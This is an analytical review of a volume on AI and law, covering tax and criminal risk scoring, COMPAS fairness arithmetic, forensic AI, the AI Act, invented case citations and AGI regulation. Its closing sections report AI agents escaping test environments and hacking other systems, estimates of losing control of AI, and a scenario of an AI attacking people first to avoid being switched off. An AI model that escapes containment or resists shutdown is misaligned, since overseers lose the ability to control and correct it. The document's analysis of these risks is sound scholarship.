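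STIR does worse against the duty to give reasons. A tax authority must explain a decision that harms someone, so that the person can contest it. The owner of a blocked account learns of the block only after it takes effect, does not learn what triggered the score, and cannot challenge the first 72 hours of the block. Bal accepts that a warning would defeat the purpose, but argues that the administration could explain the decision once it imposes the sanction. This is persuasive, because the administration could tell an owner that the account received large sums from three newly registered companies without revealing how the algorithm weighs such payments. In a 2019 article, Bal counted it in STIR's favour that only the head of the tax administration could impose sanctions. According to a note in the 2022 chapter, Poland extended this power to regional directors and heads of tax offices in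 2019, which weakens that safeguard.

Bal concludes that an explainable model is far preferable to one that is slightly more accurate but hard to understand. For STIR, however, a simpler model would not be enough, because the authorities keep its workings secret from taxpayers. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened Bal's position in February 2025, in a case about credit scoring. It held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a company claiming trade secrecy must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. That ruling concerns fully automated decisions, so it does not settle the matter for STIR.

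### Scores for offenders

*AI in Criminal Law* (Custers, chapter 11) surveys how criminals, police, prosecutors and courts use AI. Criminals use A/B testing, for example. They send out two versions of a fake bank message, see which one fools more people, and repeat the test with the winner. Much of the chapter, however, is about tools the state uses against suspects and offenders.

Risk assessment instruments estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, and courts consult them on probation and parole. Several American states use COMPAS. The Dutch probation service uses RISC, which includes OXREC, a statistical tool that calculates risk from facts about the offender. Custers writes that such tools make assessments more structured and objective but do not seem to outperform human experts. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions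 was about as accurate as COMPAS. This supports Bal's preference for explainable models, since a court that used the simple formula would lose almost no accuracy.

Custers also writes that COMPAS "seemed to systematically assign higher recidivism risks to Afro-Americans". This claim comes from a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica in a Florida county. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23 per cent of white defendants. The developer replied that similar shares of the black and white defendants with high scores went on to reoffend.

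Both sides' figures were correct. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that is equally precise for both and misses the same share of reoffenders in each must have unequal false positive rates. The table gives an invented example with a thousand people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 300 | 120 |
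| Others rated high risk | 200 | 80 |
| Precision (share of high-risk ratings that are correct) | 300 of 500 = 60% | 120 of 200 = 60% |
| Miss rate (share of reoffenders not rated high risk) | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders rated high risk) | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 800 = 10% |

A law-abiding person in group A is four times as likely to get a wrong high-risk rating as one in group B. The general formula, with r for the reoffending rate, is:

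false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If a legislator wanted a false positive rate of 10 per cent in group A too, with the same miss rate, the tool could wrongly flag only 50 people there, and its precision would rise to 300 out of 350, or 86 per cent. A high-risk rating would then mean an 86 per cent chance of reoffending in group A and a 60 per cent chance in the other group, so judges would have to interpret the same rating differently depending on the person's group.

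Hacker (2022), in lecture slides on algorithmic discrimination, lists COMPAS as a case of unequal errors, separately from cases of mislabelled or unrepresentative data. COMPAS could be unfair despite its equal precision, although the ProPublica figures don't prove that it is prejudiced. Someone has to decide which error matters more. When the state may keep a person in prison, there is a strong case for prioritising the false positive rate, because it measures how often the tool wrongly flags people who would not reoffend. The reoffending rates are also doubtful, because ProPublica counted new arrests, and the police arrest more people where they patrol more.

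COMPAS scores also go unexplained, because the tool's owner treats the weights as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing, provided the score did not decide the sentence and the judges received a written warning of its limits. The warning does not tell a defendant which answer raised the score. Stoykova (2026), in *AI ADRIFT*, a report on a seminar at the University of Groningen, describes a related problem with RisCanvi, the instrument used in Catalonia since 2009. Its designers meant it for trained teams, but its scores reach judges and prosecutors who lack that training.

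### Predictive policing and the Sweetie chatbot

Predictive policing applies the same kind of statistics before a crime. Some systems map where burglaries are likely so that the police can plan patrols. Others use personal circumstances, and sometimes social media, to estimate who may become an offender. Custers warns that crime may move elsewhere, that some groups may suffer more than others, and that officers may develop tunnel vision. Patrols can also make a prediction appear to confirm itself. If officers search more people in one district, they record more offences there, and they return because the next map shows a high risk in that district. Lelieur (2023) compares about twenty countries in *Artificial Intelligence and Administration of Criminal Justice* and notes that some have given up predictive policing or declined to adopt it.

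Custers's most striking example of AI in investigation is Sweetie 2.0, a chatbot that poses as a ten-year-old Filipino girl to identify men who seek sex with children online. According to the chapter, about 20,000 men from 71 countries contacted her believing she was real, so passing the Turing test (being mistaken for a human) "was not an issue". These figures almost certainly come from an earlier operation. In November 2013 the charity Terre des Hommes announced that some 20,000 men had approached the first Sweetie in ten weeks, and that it had identified 1,000 men from 71 countries who offered her money. That Sweetie was a computer animation, but the charity's staff conducted the conversations, so the figures are not evidence that a chatbot can fool such men. Custers's legal point, which does not depend on the figures, is that software that learns from conversations might start to provoke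 offences, which many countries would treat as entrapment.

### AI in criminal evidence

Police often struggle with the amount of data on the phones and laptops they seize. The Netherlands Forensic Institute built Hansken, which stores text, video and audio from many devices, labels them automatically and makes them searchable. Investigators get results quickly, which matters most in the first 48 hours, and overlook less. These benefits go to the prosecution, while a defence lawyer who receives only the messages that investigators selected cannot tell whether others would help the client. In a 2019 case against Iceland that raised this problem, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation on the facts, but said it would have been appropriate to let the defence search the data too.

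AI can also help to assess evidence. DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people, and software can estimate whether a suspect contributed to it. Custers stresses that the margin of error matters as well as the result. A likelihood of 95 per cent with a margin of three points lies between 92 and 98 per cent. He expects larger datasets to narrow such margins. More data reduces random error, but if the method has a systematic flaw, it also gives a narrower range around the wrong figure, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

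Bayesian statistics is a way to update a probability as new evidence comes in. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the DNA profile from a crime scene, and the culprit lives in a city of 500,000. About 50 residents would match. If the match is the only evidence against a suspect from that city, the chance that this is the right person is about 1 in 50, even though any given innocent person is very unlikely to match. Suppose a phone record is also 100 times more likely if the suspect was at the scene than if not. The odds rise from 1:49 to 100:49, a probability of about 67 per cent. This calculation fails if the two pieces of evidence depend on each other, and overlooking such dependence is a common mistake that is hard for a judge to spot.

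Custers also describes software that compares scenarios, which people find easier to judge than probabilities. It shows how far the evidence supports each scenario and where there is little evidence. For example, if the suspect visited the house as a guest a week before a burglary, their DNA on the door handle fits both the guest and burglar scenarios, so it hardly helps to choose between them.

Deepfakes, which are realistic videos or images made with AI, may become a larger problem for courts. Custers presents a 2019 address by the president of Gabon as a deepfake. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation, but the mere suspicion that it was fake fed unrest before an attempted coup. A defendant can raise the same doubt about genuine footage. Stoykova explains that social media compression removes the traces that older detection methods rely on, so experts need AI detectors. These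 detectors must be trained on fakes made by the same programs as the fakes they are meant to catch, and they are hard to explain in court.

### Collecting data and analysing it

Custers's main legal claim is that criminal law strictly regulates the collection of data but "hardly" regulates its analysis. Once the police have obtained data lawfully, they are largely free to analyse it however they like. Custers warns that suspects, like the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*, could be left not knowing where the accusations come from or what information they rest on. He proposes more transparency and participation.

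The claim goes too far as a statement about data protection law, because the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive counts the use and combination of data as processing and so regulates both. The directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin. The claim describes criminal procedure and police practice more accurately. Lelieur reports very little legislation on police use of AI, even in countries with experience of it, and many of the national researchers could not find out which systems the police used. Stoykova adds that there is little research on whether police forces apply the directive's safeguards. An October 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice follows the pattern Custers describes. The court held that the police generally need approval from a court or independent authority before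 they examine the data on a phone, but it set no standards for the software that then searches the data.

### The AI Act on police, borders and courts

The AI Act bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and the ban does not cover maps of where burglaries are likely. The act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime.

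Most other tools in this field fall into the high-risk tier:

| Field | High-risk uses include |
|---|---|
| Policing | Reoffending scores that do not rely solely on profiling; assessing the reliability of evidence; profiling during investigations; lie detectors |
| Migration | Assessing security or irregular migration risks; helping to decide asylum and visa applications; lie detectors |
| Courts | Helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to facts |

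Lie detectors at the border are legal if they meet the requirements for high-risk systems. iBorderCtrl, the European pilot project discussed in chapter 10, tested one on travellers and drew heavy criticism. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, so researchers who want to check these systems for bias may not learn that they exist.

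The AI Act's high-risk rules largely do not cover tax enforcement. The draft preamble kept tax authorities' administrative systems out of the law enforcement category, which *Error 404* criticised because the same software finds both honest mistakes and crimes. The final preamble keeps the exception, so STIR is probably not high-risk. The article is less convincing when it treats the childcare benefits scandal as a gap in the act, because systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits are on the high-risk list under a separate heading.

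Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. That may be enough to write an appeal against a refused visa. Stoykova doubts it is enough in a criminal trial, where the defence must be able to challenge and cross-examine the evidence. The defence would need to test the tool on other cases, or at least question someone who understands it, and Stoykova expects national criminal procedure will have to provide this.

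The risk tiers may also miss tools that look harmless. Software that summarises case files, Stoykova's example, can steer investigators towards particular facts or suspects without anyone noticing. The order in which a search tool such as Hansken presents its results could have the same effect. Older systems will also be slow to change. The 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, and RisCanvi will have been scoring prisoners for 21 years by then.

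## AI in legal work and the regulation of general AI

Lawyers also use AI in their own work to find precedents, check contracts and draft documents. The volume's chapters on these uses date from just before language models became good at all three, so later evidence matters more for this topic than for most others in the book.

### What lawyers thought of AI before ChatGPT

In chapter 21, *Lawyers' Perceptions on the Use of AI*, Weinstein (2022) compared ten surveys of the legal profession from 2019 to early 2021, mostly American and British. Weinstein had access to only nine of them, as the American Bar Association charged $2,000 for the other. Weinstein then questioned three British legal technology specialists who were not lawyers.

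The surveys suggest that many lawyers used AI without knowing it. Research databases and document review software often rely on machine learning, but only a third of the 331 American lawyers in a 2020 Bloomberg Law survey knew they were using it. In England and Wales, 37 per cent of solicitors who worked with data scientists and other non-lawyers used AI for due diligence (checking a company's records before a deal), compared with 16 per cent of other solicitors.

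These figures are shaky. Oxford University and the Law Society sent their survey of solicitors to more than 10,000 people and got 353 usable answers. Companies that sell legal technology ran most of the other surveys. LexisNexis, which sells analytics software that looks for patterns in past cases, found that 98 per cent of respondents thought such software improved their firm's performance. Weinstein warns of sponsorship bias but still calls the companies' annual surveys "meticulous and dispassionate". That is generous, since in another of the surveys only 7 per cent of respondents said their organisation had formal measures of what its legal technology achieved, and 21 per cent had no measures at all. Praise for the tools may therefore reflect impressions more than results.

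Weinstein also quotes a law firm leader from a 2018 interview study, who described legal work as a pyramid. The leader expected AI to take over the routine work at the bottom and speed up ordinary contracts in the middle, but not to meaningfully affect the most sophisticated work "for potentially decades". Language models have since made that prediction much less certain, because they can attempt a difficult memo as readily as a standard lease.

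### Faster work and invented cases

In the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, 30 per cent of respondents said their firms used AI tools, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The share was 46 per cent in firms with at least 100 lawyers and 18 per cent among lawyers who practised alone.

This difference is relevant to a concern Custers raised in September 2025. Leiden University's *What does the popularity of AI mean for the legal field?* reports his fear that expensive tools which require expertise will put pressure on equality of arms, the principle that each side in a trial must have a fair chance to present its case. Large firms can use such tools to search thousands of judgments for the passage they need, while their opponents may have nothing comparable.

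With a cheap chatbot, a tenant without a lawyer can now produce a presentable defence in minutes, but may not be able to tell whether the cases in it exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about material invented by AI passed 500 entries in late 2025, and many of them involve people who represented themselves. The gap between rich and poor litigants may therefore shift from writing arguments to checking them. Free public databases of judgments would make checking easier.

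Professionals also fail to check research done with AI. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim for about £90 million in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had used AI for the research, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. Specialist products reduce the problem by searching a legal database before they answer, but *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) found that leading products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of test questions. The study tested 2024 versions, so the rates don't describe today's products. It also shows that a link to a real case doesn't prove an answer correct, because the case may not support the claim.

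Custers also said in 2025 that AI was hype, that much of it was "more or less traditional data analysis", and that no tool would replace lawyers. His description of AI as data analysis fits the products in Weinstein's surveys better than it fits a model that can draft a whole contract.

### AI in lawmaking and legal scholarship

In *AI and Lawmaking*, Drahmann and Meuwese (2022) consider three uses of AI for legislators: drafting technique, the legislative process, and monitoring how laws work in practice. They judge all three to be at an early stage at best, so their case study for each is the DSO, a Dutch online system for planning law that does not necessarily contain any AI.

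The DSO lets someone who wants to build a shed look up the rules for that address and find out whether it needs a permit. Officials have to turn legal rules into questions with definite answers, such as how high the shed will be. If they do this while the rules are still in draft, they discover which terms are too vague. Drahmann and Meuwese see designing law and software in parallel as a way to learn. The system and the act it supports were due to start in January 2023 but started a year late.

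Language models then gave legislators a drafting tool that needed no such preparation. Leiden University's *To what extent is ChatGPT capable of drafting legislation?* (2023) reports on Meuwese's column on the question and notes that the program does not do too badly. In the same year, according to the Social Science Research Council, a Brazilian municipality passed the first known law written by AI. The councillor who proposed it disclosed ChatGPT's role only after the vote. Raconteur's *What happens when AI writes our laws* describes a system planned by the United Arab Emirates that would draft and amend laws, analyse court rulings and propose changes in real time. These functions cover at least two of the uses in chapter 22.

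According to the Social Science Research Council's piece, AI will shift power from the executive to the legislature, because American legislators could use it to write complex laws themselves and leave officials less discretion. In the Netherlands, AI could instead strengthen the executive, because ministries draft most bills and would have the same tools. Bar Siman Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of AI*, cites chapter 22 alongside a 2024 report that found legal research on AI in parliaments "very limited".

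Zarra's chapter 23 applies machine learning to legal scholarship about AI. An earlier study of the same kind, *Return of the AI* (Rosca, Covrig and colleagues, 2020), ran a topic model on 3,931 journal articles. The algorithm groups words that tend to occur together. "Patent", "inventor" and "novelty" might form one group, and "driver", "crash" and "insurer" another. It describes each article as a mixture of these groups, and a person then decides what each group is about. The study found 32 topics and a sharp rise in publications from 2016. Researchers normally set the number of topics themselves, so the figure of 32 is partly their choice. A topic model can show that scholars write a great deal about patents, but it can't assess the quality of their arguments.

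### Verheij's case for AI as law

In *The Study of Artificial Intelligence as Law* (Chapter 24), Verheij asks what AI can learn from law. The chapter is based on a 2019 address to researchers in AI and Law, the field that uses computers to model legal reasoning.

Verheij argues that judging takes more than applying rules to facts, and illustrates this with a Dutch case from 1967. A sign on a tower read "The Netherlands disarm", arguably in breach of a provincial landscape regulation. The Supreme Court held that it was no offence, because the regulation conflicted with freedom of speech and so had no binding force. The rules didn't specify which of them should prevail, and a sign on a tower is not an obvious example of speech. Judges in such cases start with a provisional view of the facts, the rules and the outcome, and revise all three as they meet objections. Verheij wants AI to work similarly,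 as "hybrid critical discussion systems" that combine explicit knowledge with machine learning and test competing answers against each other.

One of Verheij's examples concerns a stolen bicycle. Mary owned it, and John bought it for 20 euros. The dispute contains three arguments:

- A: Mary owns the bicycle because it was hers originally.
- B: John owns it because he bought it.
- C: John did not buy in good faith, because such a low price should have told him that it was stolen.

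A and B attack each other, and C attacks B. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung defined a set of arguments as stable if its members don't attack one another and together attack every argument outside the set. Without C, there are two stable sets, {A} and {B}, so the dispute stays open. With C, the only stable set is {A, C}, and Mary wins. Verheij built software called ArguMed on this kind of logic. With it, everyone can see which fact decided the case, and John knows what he would have to disprove.

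A system that only learns patterns may give the right answer for the wrong reason. Verheij describes a 1993 experiment in which Trevor Bench-Capon trained a neural network on invented welfare claims. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65, subject to other conditions. The network decided most cases correctly, but it had learned an age difference of about 15 years between men and women instead of five. After Bench-Capon trained it on cases that failed only one condition, it learned the five-year difference, but age still began to count too early. Accuracy alone can also mislead, as Verheij shows with an imagined machine that declares every defendant guilty. It would be right in 91 per cent of Dutch criminal cases but would give no guidance on how to decide a case.

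Verheij predicted that systems combining knowledge and data would arrive by 2025. Language models came instead, and they learned from text most of what Verheij expected researchers to build in. A current model can argue both sides of the bicycle dispute and explain why the 20 euros matter. Verheij could fairly say in 2019 that machines lacked adequate common sense, and that nobody would claim they understood language well enough to interpret legal concepts, but both statements are now out of date.

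The argument about justification has held up better. An invented precedent looks like a legal reason but has no source, and a hybrid system could reject any argument whose source it cannot find. Mathematicians already use a strict version of this, in which a language model writes a proof and a rule-based program such as Lean checks every step. Law cannot have a complete checker of that kind because, as Verheij argues, legal terms are open, a question can have several defensible answers, and the answers change over time. A program can confirm that a case exists or that the age limit is 60, but not that a sign on a tower is speech. Verheij's approach is now more useful for checking language models than as a rival way to build legal AI.

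### Should the law deal with narrow AI first?

In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (chapter 26), Mahler (2022) contrasts narrow AI, which excels only in a specific context, with AGI, which could match or surpass people across a broad range of tasks. Mahler argues that regulating narrow AI should be the priority because it already exists, while AGI may not be feasible and scenarios of a dystopian superintelligence are highly controversial.

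The chapter cites a dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Lawmakers can easily change the course of a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and it is hard to change. Rules on AGI in 2021 would have been guesses. Waiting is also riskier for AGI than for most technologies. If a system could rapidly improve itself, a possibility Mahler discusses, lawmakers might have little time between learning what the danger is and losing the power to act.

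Mahler's premise that AGI is uncertain has weakened. The chapter cites a 2018 paper in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. In a similar 2023 survey, the 50 per cent date was 2047. As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Forecasts still vary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Even Erdil's date is soon enough to matter to people drafting laws now.

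Catastrophic scenarios remain disputed, as Mahler said, but that is a poor reason to postpone precautions when the possible loss is so large. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) cites surveys in which researchers' mean estimate of the probability of losing control of AI, resulting in human extinction or something similarly bad, was 19 per cent. Some very high answers pulled up the mean; the median was 10 per cent. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. This supports Mahler's priority for 2022, when models could do far less, but gives little reassurance about stronger models.

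The premise that narrow AI was already in use was true, and the lack of good rules had already harmed families in the Dutch benefits scandal. But the AI that most people now use is not narrow in Mahler's sense, because one model writes legal briefs, computer code and school essays. Lawmakers also don't have to finish with one subject before starting on another. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI, and almost 150 of them became law.

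### What the AI Act added

Mahler points out that the 2021 proposal directly regulated only specific types of narrow AI. Within two years of the book's publication, ideas that Mahler treated as speculative had entered EU law. The final act's rules on general-purpose models presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and the voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists loss of control among the risks that providers should assess.

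The threshold is a crude measure. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model with a thirty-sixth of the calculations and stay far below the threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but only if it knows about them.

The act's timing is another weakness. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the act offers the least protection inside the laboratory, where the most capable models run first.

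General-purpose models came between narrow AI and AGI, so Mahler's division between the two became outdated. Putting narrow AI first was still reasonable in 2022, because there were no settled tests for dangerous abilities and detailed rules on AGI would probably have targeted the wrong systems. Work on narrow AI also gave the EU a bill to which it could add rules when ChatGPT appeared. Still, lawmakers could have acted earlier on a 2008 suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, cited in Mahler's notes, that the law could require researchers to report publicly how they intend to keep AI friendly. Lawmakers can impose such a duty while they know little about the technology, and they would learn from the reports, so it avoids much of Collingridge's dilemma.

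Other scholars want to go further. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin consider regulating AI as a technology, as well as its particular applications. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring some claims for damages. They fear a prisoner's dilemma in which people want to switch off an AI with different goals, the AI wants to prevent this, and each side does best by attacking first. The threat of punishment does not deter an AI that expects to be switched off anyway, but trade would give both sides something to lose. If peaceful exchange brings each side 3 units a year, and a surprise attack brings the attacker 10 units once and nothing afterwards, peace brings more in total after four years.

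This argument for legal personhood differs from the one about compensating victims. The objection that a program owns nothing does not defeat it, because the AI would acquire property by trading. A harder objection is that the AI might gain more by seizing people's land, power stations and computers than by trading. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could keep a comparative advantage, and so something to sell, even if AI did every task better. That makes trade better than no contact, but not necessarily better than seizure. If an attack brought 10 units every year, the AI would have no reason to keep the peace.

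### Five ways to look at AI

Chapter 27 questions how lawyers picture AI in the first place. Liu and Sobocki (2026), in *Influence, Immersion, Intensity, Integration, Interaction*, a Persian translation of the chapter, argue that legal debate has stagnated because it treats AI as a separate, artificial thing that acts on people from outside. They offer five other frames:

| Frame | What it draws attention to |
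|---|---|
| Influence | AI steers behaviour |
| Immersion | Physical and virtual reality merge |
| Intensity | Technology sharpens or prolongs experiences |
| Integration | The boundary between people and AI blurs |
| Interaction | Feedback makes cause and effect hard to separate |

Their example of influence is a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered users' news feeds and found that it could shift their mood. The measured effect was tiny, but the experiment included nearly 700,000 people. None of them received a decision they could appeal, so a right to an explanation of decisions would not have helped them. The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems comes closer to covering the experiment, but a slightly worse mood would hardly count as the significant harm it requires.
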